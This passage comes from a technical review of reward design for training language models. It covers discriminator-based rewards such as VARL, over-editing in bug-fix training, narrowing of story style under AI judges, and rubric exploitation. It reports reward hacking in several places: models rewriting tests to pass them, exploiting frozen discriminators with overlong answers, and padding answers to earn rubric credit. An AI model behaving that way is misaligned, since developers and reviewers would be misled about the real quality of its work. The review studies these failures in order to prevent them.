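| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
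| Mathematics problems, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO came closest to RLVR on the number game, where a critic can check an answer by working out one sum. On the mathematics problems, where checking can be as hard as solving, RLVR's reliable verifier gave it a lead of 9 or 10 percentage points. RARO also took more training steps than RLVR to reach similar accuracy on the number game, because the critic must first learn to judge answers. RARO is most useful for tasks where RLVR cannot run, such as writing poetry. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poems to the published originals 25% of the time when the model was trained with RARO, compared with 6% when it was fine-tuned instead.

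These results seem inconsistent with VARL's, where the discriminator alone barely improved arithmetic. But VARL's discriminator scores each answer on its own, without reasoning first, while RARO's critic reasons before comparing the answer with an expert's. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, it output a tie every time and the policy stopped learning. VARL's discriminator only has to detect rewritten tests, which it can do even if it cannot check the arithmetic.

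Like VARL, GAD scores answers with a discriminator that outputs a number without reasoning. With GPT-4o judging answers to ordinary chat requests, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.1, about the same as its teacher GPT-5-Chat at 51.7. Plain fine-tuning reached 50.6. Ye and colleagues also ran a toy simulation that complicates the claim that discriminators protect variety. The teacher's outputs formed several clusters, and the student could represent only one. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability across all the clusters, while adversarial training concentrated it on those it could represent. A discriminator rewards outputs that the model underuses, but this helps variety only if the model can produce them alongside its other outputs.

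Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, avoid the contest altogether. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, passes each output through a frozen copy of the starting model and records its internal activity as a list of numbers, φ. The reward for a rollout is

2 × (similarity to the demonstration) − 2 × (average similarity to the other rollouts)

where similarity is the product of the two lists. Suppose the demonstrations split evenly between two unrelated styles, A and B, and the policy always writes in style A. An A output earns 1 − 2 = −1 on average, and a B output would earn 1 − 0 = 1. Once the policy splits evenly as well, both earn zero. The second term thus does the same work as the discriminator's falling score for an overused trait.

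Their best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming questions were:

| Training | Solved on one try | Solved within 16 tries | Prediction error on human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| RLVR | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.77 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.21 |

The last column shows the average negative log-probability per token that the model assigned to solutions it had not trained on. RLVR more than doubled this value. Energy-based fine-tuning lowered it and matched RLVR's accuracy without running any tests. The models were small, and each training rollout was only eight tokens long.

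Damani and colleagues object that this method matches a fixed set of statistics, whereas a discriminator can detect a new difference between the policy's outputs and the examples as soon as it develops. This helps against reward hacking because nobody knows beforehand which difference will matter. A fixed target has the advantage that it cannot oscillate in response to the policy.

### Conditions under which the discriminator could fail

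VARL's protection against cheating comes from the demonstrations, so it weakens as they get worse. If 60% of the demonstrations and half of the model's passing answers rewrote the test, the ideal discriminator would score rewritten tests 0.55 and honest solutions 0.44. Both parts of the reward would then favour cheating. Damani and colleagues tested only the case where 10% of the demonstrations cheated. Developers with an exact check could filter the demonstrations, but Khalifa and colleagues found that filtering alone kept cheating near zero on Countdown-Code.

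A correct solution can also earn no more than a wrong answer if it has a feature that appears in no demonstration, because the ideal discriminator gives such a solution a score of zero. The feature map can reduce this problem by hiding parts of the output from the discriminator. On the arithmetic task, the discriminator was not given the reasoning, so the policy could search through many more combinations than the fine-tuned model did. But where the best solution is one that nobody has written yet, the pressure to resemble the examples would make it harder to find.

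The feature map can also hide cheating from the discriminator. If a coding agent copies the published fix for a bug, it submits code that a person wrote. A discriminator that reads only the final code would take it for a demonstration, so developers would have to include the agent's commands among the features and collect demonstrations that also record commands.

The discriminator is a learned reward, and a policy can exploit it like any other. Ye and colleagues compared their method with a version whose discriminator was frozen before the policy's training began. After about 300 steps, the policy was exploiting the frozen discriminator with overlong answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept retraining the discriminator, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps. Retraining seems necessary, but it brings back the instability that Arulkumaran and Lillrank warned about. RARO's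 rewards oscillated during training on poetry, and Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

All the VARL experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the arithmetic task, the model cheated crudely, by replacing a whole test in a single answer. Khalifa and colleagues note that their environment doesn't cover exploits spread over many steps or hidden behind innocent-looking reasoning. A larger policy would probably find subtler exploits. Its discriminator could be larger too, but these experiments don't show which would improve faster.

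## Bug fixes that pass the tests but rewrite the program

Researchers call it *over-editing* when a model changes more code than a bug fix requires. A one-line correction and a rewritten function earn the same reward if both pass the tests. But someone usually has to review the change before it goes into the program, and a rewritten function takes longer to check because the reviewer has to read all of it. The new code may also break things that the tests don't cover.

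### An experiment on 22,000 buggy programs

Damani and colleagues tested whether their discriminator could prevent over-editing, using RunBugRun, a collection of programs submitted to programming competitions. Each example contains a problem statement, a buggy Python program, unit tests and a human-written fix. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 examples and tested it on 500 others, with no problem appearing in both sets. They prompted the model to correct the code and "not rewrite everything from scratch".

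They measured the size of a fix by *token edit distance*. This lines up the buggy and fixed programs so that they share as many tokens as possible in the same order, then counts the tokens that the fix deletes or inserts. If the longest shared sequence has S tokens,

edit distance = tokens in the buggy program + tokens in the fix − 2S

Suppose a program should add two numbers but subtracts them:

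```
total = a - b
print(total)
```

This program has 9 tokens, counting each name, operator, bracket and comma as one. Changing the minus to a plus deletes one token and inserts another, so the distance is 2. Replacing both lines with `print(sum([a, b]))` also fixes the bug. That version has 11 tokens and shares only three of them with the original in the same order, so its distance is 9 + 11 − 6 = 14.

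VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as ordinary RLVR, and the sizes of its edits closely matched those of the human fixes. The RLVR model made much larger edits. Damani and colleagues read its outputs and found that it had learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning and training on the discriminator's score alone both produced small edits but did little to improve accuracy. With 500 test programs, the margin of error on an accuracy of 65% is about 4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between VARL and RLVR.

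The model probably learned to rewrite programs because the prompt included the problem statement, so it could solve the problem from scratch. The instruction not to rewrite had no effect on the reward, so training favours rewriting if it passes the tests more often than trying to fix the bug.

Small edits are easier to learn from examples than correctness because each example shows how little the programmer changed but not why the change was right. If a fix changes one operator in a 100-token program, a model can get the other 99 tokens right by copying them, without understanding the bug. The demonstrations also contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to skip it. But the lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on the discriminator alone did reason and still didn't become more accurate.

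Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on minimal repairs of programs into which they had inserted bugs. The model fixed 93% of new programs when the bugs were of the kinds it had trained on, and 46% when they were of other kinds. In both cases, its successful fixes changed very little code.

### One program and three repairs

In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, the program has to order a list of numbers to make the sum of the differences between neighbours as large as possible. For 1, 2 and 3, the best total is 3, from the order 1, 3, 2. The buggy program uses a sound method, which sorts the numbers, multiplies each by a suitable coefficient and adds the results. But it tries to store the result of Python's `.sort()`, which reorders a list without returning it, and it writes powers with `^`, which means something else in Python.

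The fine-tuned model replaced both occurrences of `^` with the correct operator, `**`, but left the sorting mistake, so the program still crashed. The VARL model made the same replacements and also moved the sort to its own line, which made the program correct. Ignoring spaces and line breaks, the edit distance is 4 for the fine-tuned model and 5 for the VARL model, so the failed repair was one token short of a working one.

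The RLVR model discarded the coefficients and wrote a new function that sorts the numbers and then adds the differences between neighbours. This gives the smallest possible total instead of the largest. For 1, 2 and 3 it prints 2. The example shows what a rewrite can discard, but it makes RLVR look worse than it was, because the model's overall accuracy was close to VARL's.

### Correctness alone makes edits larger

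In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how edits changed during RLVR. They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. One set of runs rewarded only correctness, and another added a penalty for large edits. Each cell of the table gives the share of attempts that passed the tests, then the share that passed with an edit no larger than the reference fix.

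| Model and language | Before training | Correctness only | With edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Python | 86% / 61% | 90% / 47% | 91% / 82% |
| 7 billion, Verilog | 57% / 37% | 68% / 8% | 69% / 68% |
| 3 billion, Python | 54% / 34% | 81% / 34% | 79% / 68% |
| 3 billion, Verilog | 46% / 34% | 48% / 19% | 53% / 37% |

In every row, training on correctness alone raised the pass rate and lowered the share of passing fixes that were small. For the larger model on Verilog, that share fell from 64% to 12%. The comparison is good evidence that the reward caused the over-editing, because it covers the same models before and after training.

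The tendency to rewrite programs also carried over to another language. After the researchers trained the larger model on Python with the correctness reward, its pass rate on Verilog fell from 57% to 49%, and the share of its attempts that were small, correct fixes fell from 36% to 11%. On a Python rounding task, the model replaced a mostly correct function with one that rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15. The model trained with the edit penalty swapped two rounding operations and left the rest unchanged.

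Rewards for correctness also don't measure speed. *RLPF* (2026) compares rewards using the same model, data and random seed. When the model was trained only on correctness, 36.6% of its correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward included performance. The exact difference is uncertain because the comparison used only one seed.

### Putting edit size in the reward

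Damani and colleagues did not compare VARL with the obvious alternative, a reward that penalizes large edits. Edit distance takes a few lines of code to compute, and the results above suggest that a direct penalty works well.

Ke and colleagues apply their penalty only to prompts where most rollouts pass, so that the model doesn't neglect correctness. A failed fix earns 0. A passing fix earns

1 − β × σ(z)

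where z is the number of standard deviations by which its edit is larger than the average passing edit in its group, σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose all eight rollouts pass, four with small edits and four with equally large ones. With β at 0.05, the small edits earn about 0.987 and the large ones 0.963. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns this difference of 0.024 into advantages of +1 and −1. Without the penalty, all eight would earn 1 and the model would learn nothing from the group. The penalty therefore has most of its effect on bugs the model already fixes reliably. Raising β to 0.25 lowered the larger model's pass rate on Python from 91% to 89% and produced fewer small correct fixes.

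Zhu and colleagues used a simpler reward. A failed fix scored −0.2, and a passing fix scored 0.1 minus its excess edit, which is the fraction of the program that the fix changes minus the fraction that the smallest fix would change. On unfamiliar kinds of bugs, the model trained with this reward passed 78% of the time with an average excess of 0.05, compared with 74% and 0.19 for a model trained on correctness alone. On real Java bugs, it changed an average of 35 tokens per fix, compared with 52 for the untrained model, though both models repaired only about 7% of those bugs.

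In both studies, the researchers or a model had inserted most of the bugs into working programs, so a small correct fix almost always existed. Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding small edits without running any tests still gave a pass rate of 78%, because small edits in their data tended to be correct. The bugs in RunBugRun are real mistakes, so a penalty on large edits may work less well there. Still, these results don't suggest that a developer who only wants smaller edits needs a discriminator.

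### What maintainers reject

Reviewers care about more than edit size. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches to three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. That figure accounts for their strictness, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had already accepted.

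Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug, so they were ordinary false positives that better tests might catch. Because the models had only one attempt and no feedback, METR does not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

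An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the 15 patches the researchers reviewed was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own.

More recent models still fall well short of maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers write the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects. A patch's score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any essential criterion. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, reports in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on a harder version released in October.

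Released models over-edit too. Zhu and colleagues inserted small bugs into 400 Python functions and asked frontier models to fix them. One bug could be fixed by changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly checks and conversions that no test required. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced their average excess edit from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised their pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Models therefore seem to over-edit partly because they assume that users who ask for a fix want more robust code.

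These studies show that passing tests is a poor guide to quality, but they don't show how much RLVR contributes to the problem. METR suggests, but did not test, that training on automatic checks may make models better at whatever such checks can measure. Other stages of training could also be responsible. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites evidence that reward models trained on human preferences favour longer answers. Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether long reasoning also leads to long code.

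### A learned signal or a list of penalties

The best argument for a discriminator is that nobody can list everything a good reviewer notices. In one FrontierCode task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly, but it will break if someone later changes where the function sends its output. A penalty on edit size would not detect this. The maintainers had anticipated this mistake, but they and their colleagues spent more than 40 hours on each task, and a training set needs thousands of tasks.

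Hand-written penalties can also backfire. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for complex code to their reward, the model's fixes became more complex than with the edit penalty alone, perhaps because the measure was too coarse for small repairs. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes policies that learned to write trivial code to satisfy an automatic quality score. In one of Kadam's own experiments, models repeatedly revised their code without extra training, using feedback from a program that counts common faults. The counts fell, but an AI judge rated the code lower for every model. Combining several rewards doesn't reliably avoid such problems. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), some combinations made programs longer without making them more accurate.

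A discriminator learns whatever habits the demonstrations contain, and people who write competition programs have little reason to make their code easy to maintain. It also needs thousands of human fixes, while Ke and colleagues' penalty needs none. The most important limitation is that Damani and colleagues measured only accuracy and edit size in this experiment, so they have not shown that VARL improves naming, structure or anything else that a simple penalty would miss.

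A fair test would train copies of one model on RunBugRun with different rewards, using the same computing power and several random seeds. One group would use VARL, another the tests plus an edit penalty, and another the tests plus a longer list of penalties. The comparison should also include an RLVR model that writes several fixes and submits the smallest one that passes, since Kadam found that sampling several programs and choosing the best matched or beat many techniques that are more complex. Programmers would then compare pairs of correct fixes of similar size without knowing which method produced each one. If they preferred VARL's fixes, the discriminator would have learned something beyond edit size. If they had no preference, the penalty would be the better choice because it takes less computation and is easier to understand.

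### When a rewrite is the better fix

Some programs need a rewrite. A competition program that checks every pair of a million numbers will exceed the time limit no matter how its author adjusts individual lines. A large edit can be reasonable even for a simple inserted bug. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 large edits that passed the tests, and about 18% of those they could classify were valid alternative fixes.

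Both edit penalties make some allowance for bugs that need large changes. Ke and colleagues compare passing fixes only with each other, so a rewrite still earns nearly the full reward when nothing smaller passes. Zhu and colleagues subtract the size of the reference fix, which permits a large edit when the reference fix is large. VARL's discriminator reads the problem and the buggy program along with the fix, so it could learn which kinds of bugs lead people to make larger changes.

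The penalties are most likely to do harm when the tests are weak. A model might add one line that returns the expected answer for the input that failed, leaving the faulty method in place. If the tests don't include other inputs of that kind, this patch passes, and with an edit penalty it gets a higher reward than a correct rewrite. A discriminator might flag the added line as something people rarely write, provided the human fixes it was trained on don't contain the same trick.

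## Stories that score higher and grow more alike

No program can check whether a short story is good, so researchers who train models to write fiction by reinforcement learning replace the verifier with an AI judge and reward the stories it prefers. This is not strictly RLVR, because the judge's preferences can't be checked against a correct answer. The method shows what happens when training raises a single score on a task with many good answers. The results are only indirect evidence about RLVR, but they are relevant because an ordinary verifier also scores each output separately.

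### An experiment with Reddit stories

Damani and colleagues collected 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit, each paired with a user's story that other users had rated highly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these stories, then trained copies of the fine-tuned model with several methods. In the RLVR run, a small judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, compared each new story with the human story for the same prompt. The reward was 1 if the judge preferred the new story and 0 otherwise. VARL multiplied that reward by the discriminator's score, as in the arithmetic task.

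The final test used 200 other prompts and a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, with different instructions, so that a policy would gain less from exploiting quirks of the first judge. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, and RLVR did slightly better. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so RLVR's small lead may be due to chance.

The RLVR model's stories had become much more uniform. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods.

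In one prompt, elves and dwarves have received a portal to another realm, and humans have built their own. The model that had only been fine-tuned wrote about a man named Eric, who takes a deep breath five times and finds a friendly village. The RLVR model described gates a thousand metres high, a sky that turns yellow and then black, and "a weeping, heaving, shuddering, massive column of humanity". Its narrator decides that the world is doomed.

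The training judge's instructions may have encouraged this. They listed imagery and tension as signs of a good story, told the judge not to prefer a story just for being shorter, and included no warning against excess. A policy can score well under such instructions by adding imagery and menace to every story, whatever the prompt. GPT-5.5's instructions warned against inflated prose, but the RLVR model still scored at least as well as VARL with that judge. Damani and colleagues did not train with other instructions, so this explanation is a guess.

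### Entropy and distance from human stories

To measure variety, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, tone, pacing and type of ending. *Feature entropy* measures how evenly a model's stories are spread over the labels for a feature. If p is the share of stories with a given label,

entropy = −Σ p ln p

*Total variation distance* compares the model's shares with the human shares, q:

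distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

They averaged each measure over the 15 features.

Tone has ten possible labels. Suppose the human stories use each label 10% of the time, while the RLVR model makes half its stories ominous and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine tones. The entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, for the human stories and ln 6, or 1.79, for the model's, so the model's tones are about as varied as six equally common ones. The distance is ½ × (0.40 + 9 × 0.044), or 0.40, so 40% of the model's stories would need a different tone to match the human shares. The even spread over the other nine tones is invented, but the distance for tone must be at least 0.40 however those nine are distributed.

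By these measures, RLVR's stories had the lowest entropy of any method and were the farthest from the human stories, while VARL's stayed varied and close to the human ones.

High entropy is not always desirable, because some of the features describe quality, including coherence and how well the story follows the prompt. A model that always wrote coherent stories would have lower entropy than one that sometimes rambled. The averages also treat each feature separately. If half of a model's stories were sad first-person horror and the other half were cheerful third-person comedy, each feature would look evenly split even though the model wrote only two kinds of story. The 200 stories probably answer 200 different prompts, so the figures are weak evidence of how much stories for the same prompt would differ, whereas the diversity measure for the puzzles compared answers to one problem.

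### How much of the flattening comes from RLVR

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, tracked how the fiction written by OLMo 32B changed during training. They gave versions of the model from successive training stages the openings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and compared the continuations with the originals. One stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

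| Version | Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | Evenness of topic shifts: variation lost compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | 8% |
| After SFT | 0.84 | 15% |
| After DPO | 0.49 | 22% |
| After RLVR | 0.52 | 22% |

The last column concerns the rhythm of subject changes. Human writers stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump, whereas the trained model moved in more even steps. For this model, nearly all of the narrowing on both measures happened before RLVR began. Part of the change between the base model and SFT may come from the different prompt formats the two versions needed, but that doesn't affect the comparison between DPO and RLVR.

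The model's emotional tone also became bland, whereas the model in the Reddit experiment became ominous. Sentences with neutral emotion rose from about 13% in the base model to 45% after RLVR, compared with 29% in the human text, while sentences expressing conflict fell to 7.5%, compared with 20%. The two studies used different models and measures, but the contrast suggests that a policy narrows towards whatever its particular training favours, rather than towards one style common to all training.

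### What the discriminator reads

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite first describes each story under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style and originality), using at most three sentences for each. The story discriminator receives only these descriptions and has to distinguish those of human stories from those of the model's stories.

When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories instead of the descriptions, it relied heavily on length. If human stories tend to be longer than the model's, a discriminator can score well by favouring long ones. The policy then writes longer stories until they are as long as the human ones or longer, and the discriminator starts favouring short ones. In the experiment, story length swung widely during training, and the policy received lower rewards from the judge. The descriptions are all of similar length, which removes most of this cue.

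The instructions for the style section ask about tone and descriptive richness, the two features where VARL's advantage over RLVR is most visible, so VARL was optimising something close to what the evaluation measured. This is a fair use of the method, since developers are supposed to choose features they care about, but the results are weaker evidence that the discriminator preserves qualities nobody specified. A description also omits most of the wording, so the discriminator could easily miss an overused phrase or a name that recurs in every story.

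A KL penalty worked less well than VARL. Damani and colleagues trained models with RLVR using KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Stronger penalties brought the stories closer to human ones but limited the gain in win rate, and even the strongest left the stories farther from human ones than VARL did. One reason may be that the reference model was flawed. Fine-tuning had lowered the original Llama model's win rate and moved its stories farther from the human distribution, because they lost coherence and repeated themselves in loops.

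### When AI judges score both quality and style

GPT-5.5 both chose the winners and labelled the styles, so the experiment's main results all rest on one model's judgement. How far to trust that judgement depends on the task.

AI models seem fairly reliable at labelling. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared an AI judge's labels for genre, style and tone with human labels. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. However, that judge had only three tones to choose from, while GPT-5.5 had ten, including dark, tense and ominous, which readers could easily confuse. If GPT-5.5 called a human story dark and a similar RLVR story ominous, the distance between the two would look larger than it was. Such inconsistent labels alone probably don't explain the jump from 10% to more than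 50%.

Judging quality is harder. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on pairs of mostly Chinese texts with a recorded preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the preferred text 53% of the time for creative writing and 47% for everyday messages, which is close to chance. The best judge, trained on 200,000 of the company's own comparisons, reached 65% and 63%. When Claude scored pairs to create training data, it also favoured whichever text came first about 60% of the time. GPT-5.5 is much newer and may do better, but it is more important to check the win rates of 2% and 22% with human readers than to check the labels.

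Jia and colleagues also found that one of their models scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public automatic benchmark for writing, even though it had begun to write gibberish during training. That was the highest score in their comparison. Their own evaluation model gave the same model a low score.

### Comparing two texts by written principles

The model that wrote gibberish had been trained against a scalar reward model, which reads one text and returns one number. Jia and colleagues replaced this reward model with a judge that reads two texts written for the same request. The judge writes down the principles that matter for that request, criticises both texts against them, then scores each from 0 to 10.

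Their training algorithm compares the policy's texts with each other, so it doesn't need human stories as references. For each request, the policy writes a group of texts, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. Every text that the judge scores above the reference gets an advantage of +1, and every other text gets −1. If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly all the texts get the same advantage, so the algorithm discards any group whose advantages add up to more than 60% of the group size in either direction. For example, it keeps a group of 16 with ten +1s and six −1s, which add up to 4, or 25%, but discards one with 14 +1s and two −1s, which add up to 12, or 75%.

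| Training of Qwen3-32B-Base | Company's writing test | Average length | Average length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | – | – |
| Scalar reward model | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The last column counts passages in which the model explains or praises its own work, which reward models often score highly. The pairwise judge largely prevented these passages, even though it predicted the recorded preferences less accurately than the scalar model (57.5% against 64.7% on creative writing). A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation by a policy trained against it. But Jia and colleagues changed both the judge and the training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

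Human evaluations showed smaller gains. For a second, already fine-tuned model, evaluators preferred the version trained with the pairwise judge in 47 cases and the fine-tuned version in 13, with 106 ties. Against a version trained with the scalar model, the pairwise version won 28 to 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. Jia and colleagues did not measure diversity, and nothing in their reward protects it, since a judge that favors ominous stories would still pick an ominous story over the reference.

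### Rewarding stories for being different

Other researchers reward variety directly. Chung and colleagues (2025) modified DPO to give more weight to good responses that differ from the others for the same prompt. DARLING (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward both quality and differences in meaning. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos argue that such methods reduce variety to a single signal, even though two stories can use different words and still share a genre, mood and plot.

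Their own method, DivLM, specifies which kinds of variety to reward. They first train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 18 million tokens of fiction. They then add back 60% of the difference between the ordinary base and instruction-following versions, so that the model can follow prompts without returning entirely to its earlier writing patterns. Finally, they apply GRPO to groups of ten stories per prompt. An AI judge checks whether each story follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no commentary about itself. A story must pass at least two of these checks to earn the diversity reward.

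That reward averages four parts, for genre, style, tone and names. Each of the first three is highest when the group is spread evenly over the categories. There are nine genres, so an even spread of ten stories would put one or two in each. If six of the ten share a genre, each of those six gets 0.5 for genre, while a story that is alone in its genre gets 1. For names, the reward is

(1 − average share of the other stories that use the same name)⁵

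Suppose a story has two characters, one whose name also appears in four of the other nine stories and one whose name is unique. On average, each name appears in 22% of the other stories, so the reward is 0.78⁵, or about 0.28. A rare choice earns more than a common one in the same group, so the bonus remains after GRPO subtracts the group mean.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared DivLM with Chung and colleagues' method and with DQO, a 2026 method that rewards responses for being far apart according to a text-embedding model. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts:

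| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | AI-scored quality (0–1) | AI-scored diversity (0–1) | Human-rated quality (1–5) | Human-rated diversity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.92 | 0.38 | – | – |
| DQO | 0.98 | 0.38 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Chung and colleagues' method | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The human ratings, which also favour DivLM, are better evidence than the AI diversity scores because those scores use the same formulas as DivLM's reward. When DivLM's developers reran Chung and colleagues' method on their own data, fewer than 2% of the stories were complete. The rerun shows how easily a reward for difference can produce stories that differ because they are incomplete, though it doesn't show that the original work failed. The developers did not test DARLING.

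When embedding distance alone replaced the four-part reward, the stories moved farther apart by that measure but varied less in style than the untrained model's. In another test, without the extra fiction, reinforcement learning raised AI-scored diversity only from 0.38 to 0.45, perhaps because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already writes.

VARL's target is the human proportions, in which 10% of stories are ominous, while DivLM's is equal shares of its three tones (humorous, sombre and neutral), even for a prompt about a funeral. Equal shares suit a writer who wants ten contrasting ideas, but the human proportions seem a better target for a model that writes one story per request, since most prompts suit some tones better than others.

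### Taking the reward from a reference text

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tried to build something close to a verifier. Their method, RLVRR, starts from a good answer to each prompt. A language model lists the answer's key points and picks out keywords for each, which make up about 15% of the text. The model also writes small programs that check measurable aspects of style, such as length and formatting. During training, the reward is the average of the keyword and style scores, so no AI judge has to read the policy's outputs.

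The keyword score depends on order. For each key point, it divides the length of the longest sequence of keywords that the reference and the answer share by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. Suppose the reference has the keywords *portal*, *elves*, *war* and *treaty*. An answer that mentions all four but puts the war before the elves matches a sequence of three and scores 3/4. An answer that repeats the list three times matches all four but has 12 keyword occurrences, so it scores 4/12.

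When Jiang and colleagues left out this division and simply counted which keywords appeared, the policy wrote extremely long answers to include as many as possible. Its average score over five tests of instruction following dropped to 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method, 28.8 for training against a learned reward model, and 26.7 for fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples.

Answers trained to match a reference shared about as many word sequences as those trained with a learned reward model. Self-BLEU, which measures this overlap among a model's answers, was 24.0 for RLVRR and 23.9 for the learned reward model. But Self-BLEU would not detect the similarity between five stories that tell the same plot in different words.

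The references came from GPT-4o-mini, and none of the tests focused on fiction. A safety instruction has points that every good answer should include, but a story prompt doesn't. Rewarding the keywords of one story about a portal would push the policy towards that story's plot. Using several references, as Jiang and colleagues do, gives the policy more freedom, but only among the plots in those references.

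### Rubrics that reward saying more

A *rubric* breaks quality into a list of weighted criteria. An AI verifier marks each one as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics are easier to inspect than a single overall preference, but policies exploit them too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

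The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers but played no part in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training verifier that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic.

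A stronger verifier did not solve the second problem, which was in the rubrics. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but less concise (by 2.91 points), less relevant (by 1.10) and less accurate (by 0.85).

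Most of the criteria gave credit for including something, and these carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for criteria that penalised faults or required the verifier to check that a statement was true. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or misleading. The instructions for the judge of the Reddit stories were similarly one-sided. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and they ran each configuration once.

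They also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept climbing. The sign detects when a policy stops learning to satisfy the rubric, but it can't detect that the rubric is incomplete.

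Later work in 2026 addresses different parts of the problem:

- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in an AI judge, so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit each one.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to one fixed list.
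- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.

When a rubric lacks a needed penalty, repairing it looks more promising than randomly dropping criteria, which cannot add the missing one. But even a repaired rubric would judge fiction one story at a time, and a criterion such as "avoids an ominous tone" would be wrong for a ghost story.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

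When training rewards a habit in one setting, the habit can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened in widely used products. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175% more often, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The model used the words in metaphors, such as calling a software fault a little goblin. Each metaphor was harmless and no test score fell, so the habit attracted little concern until it grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

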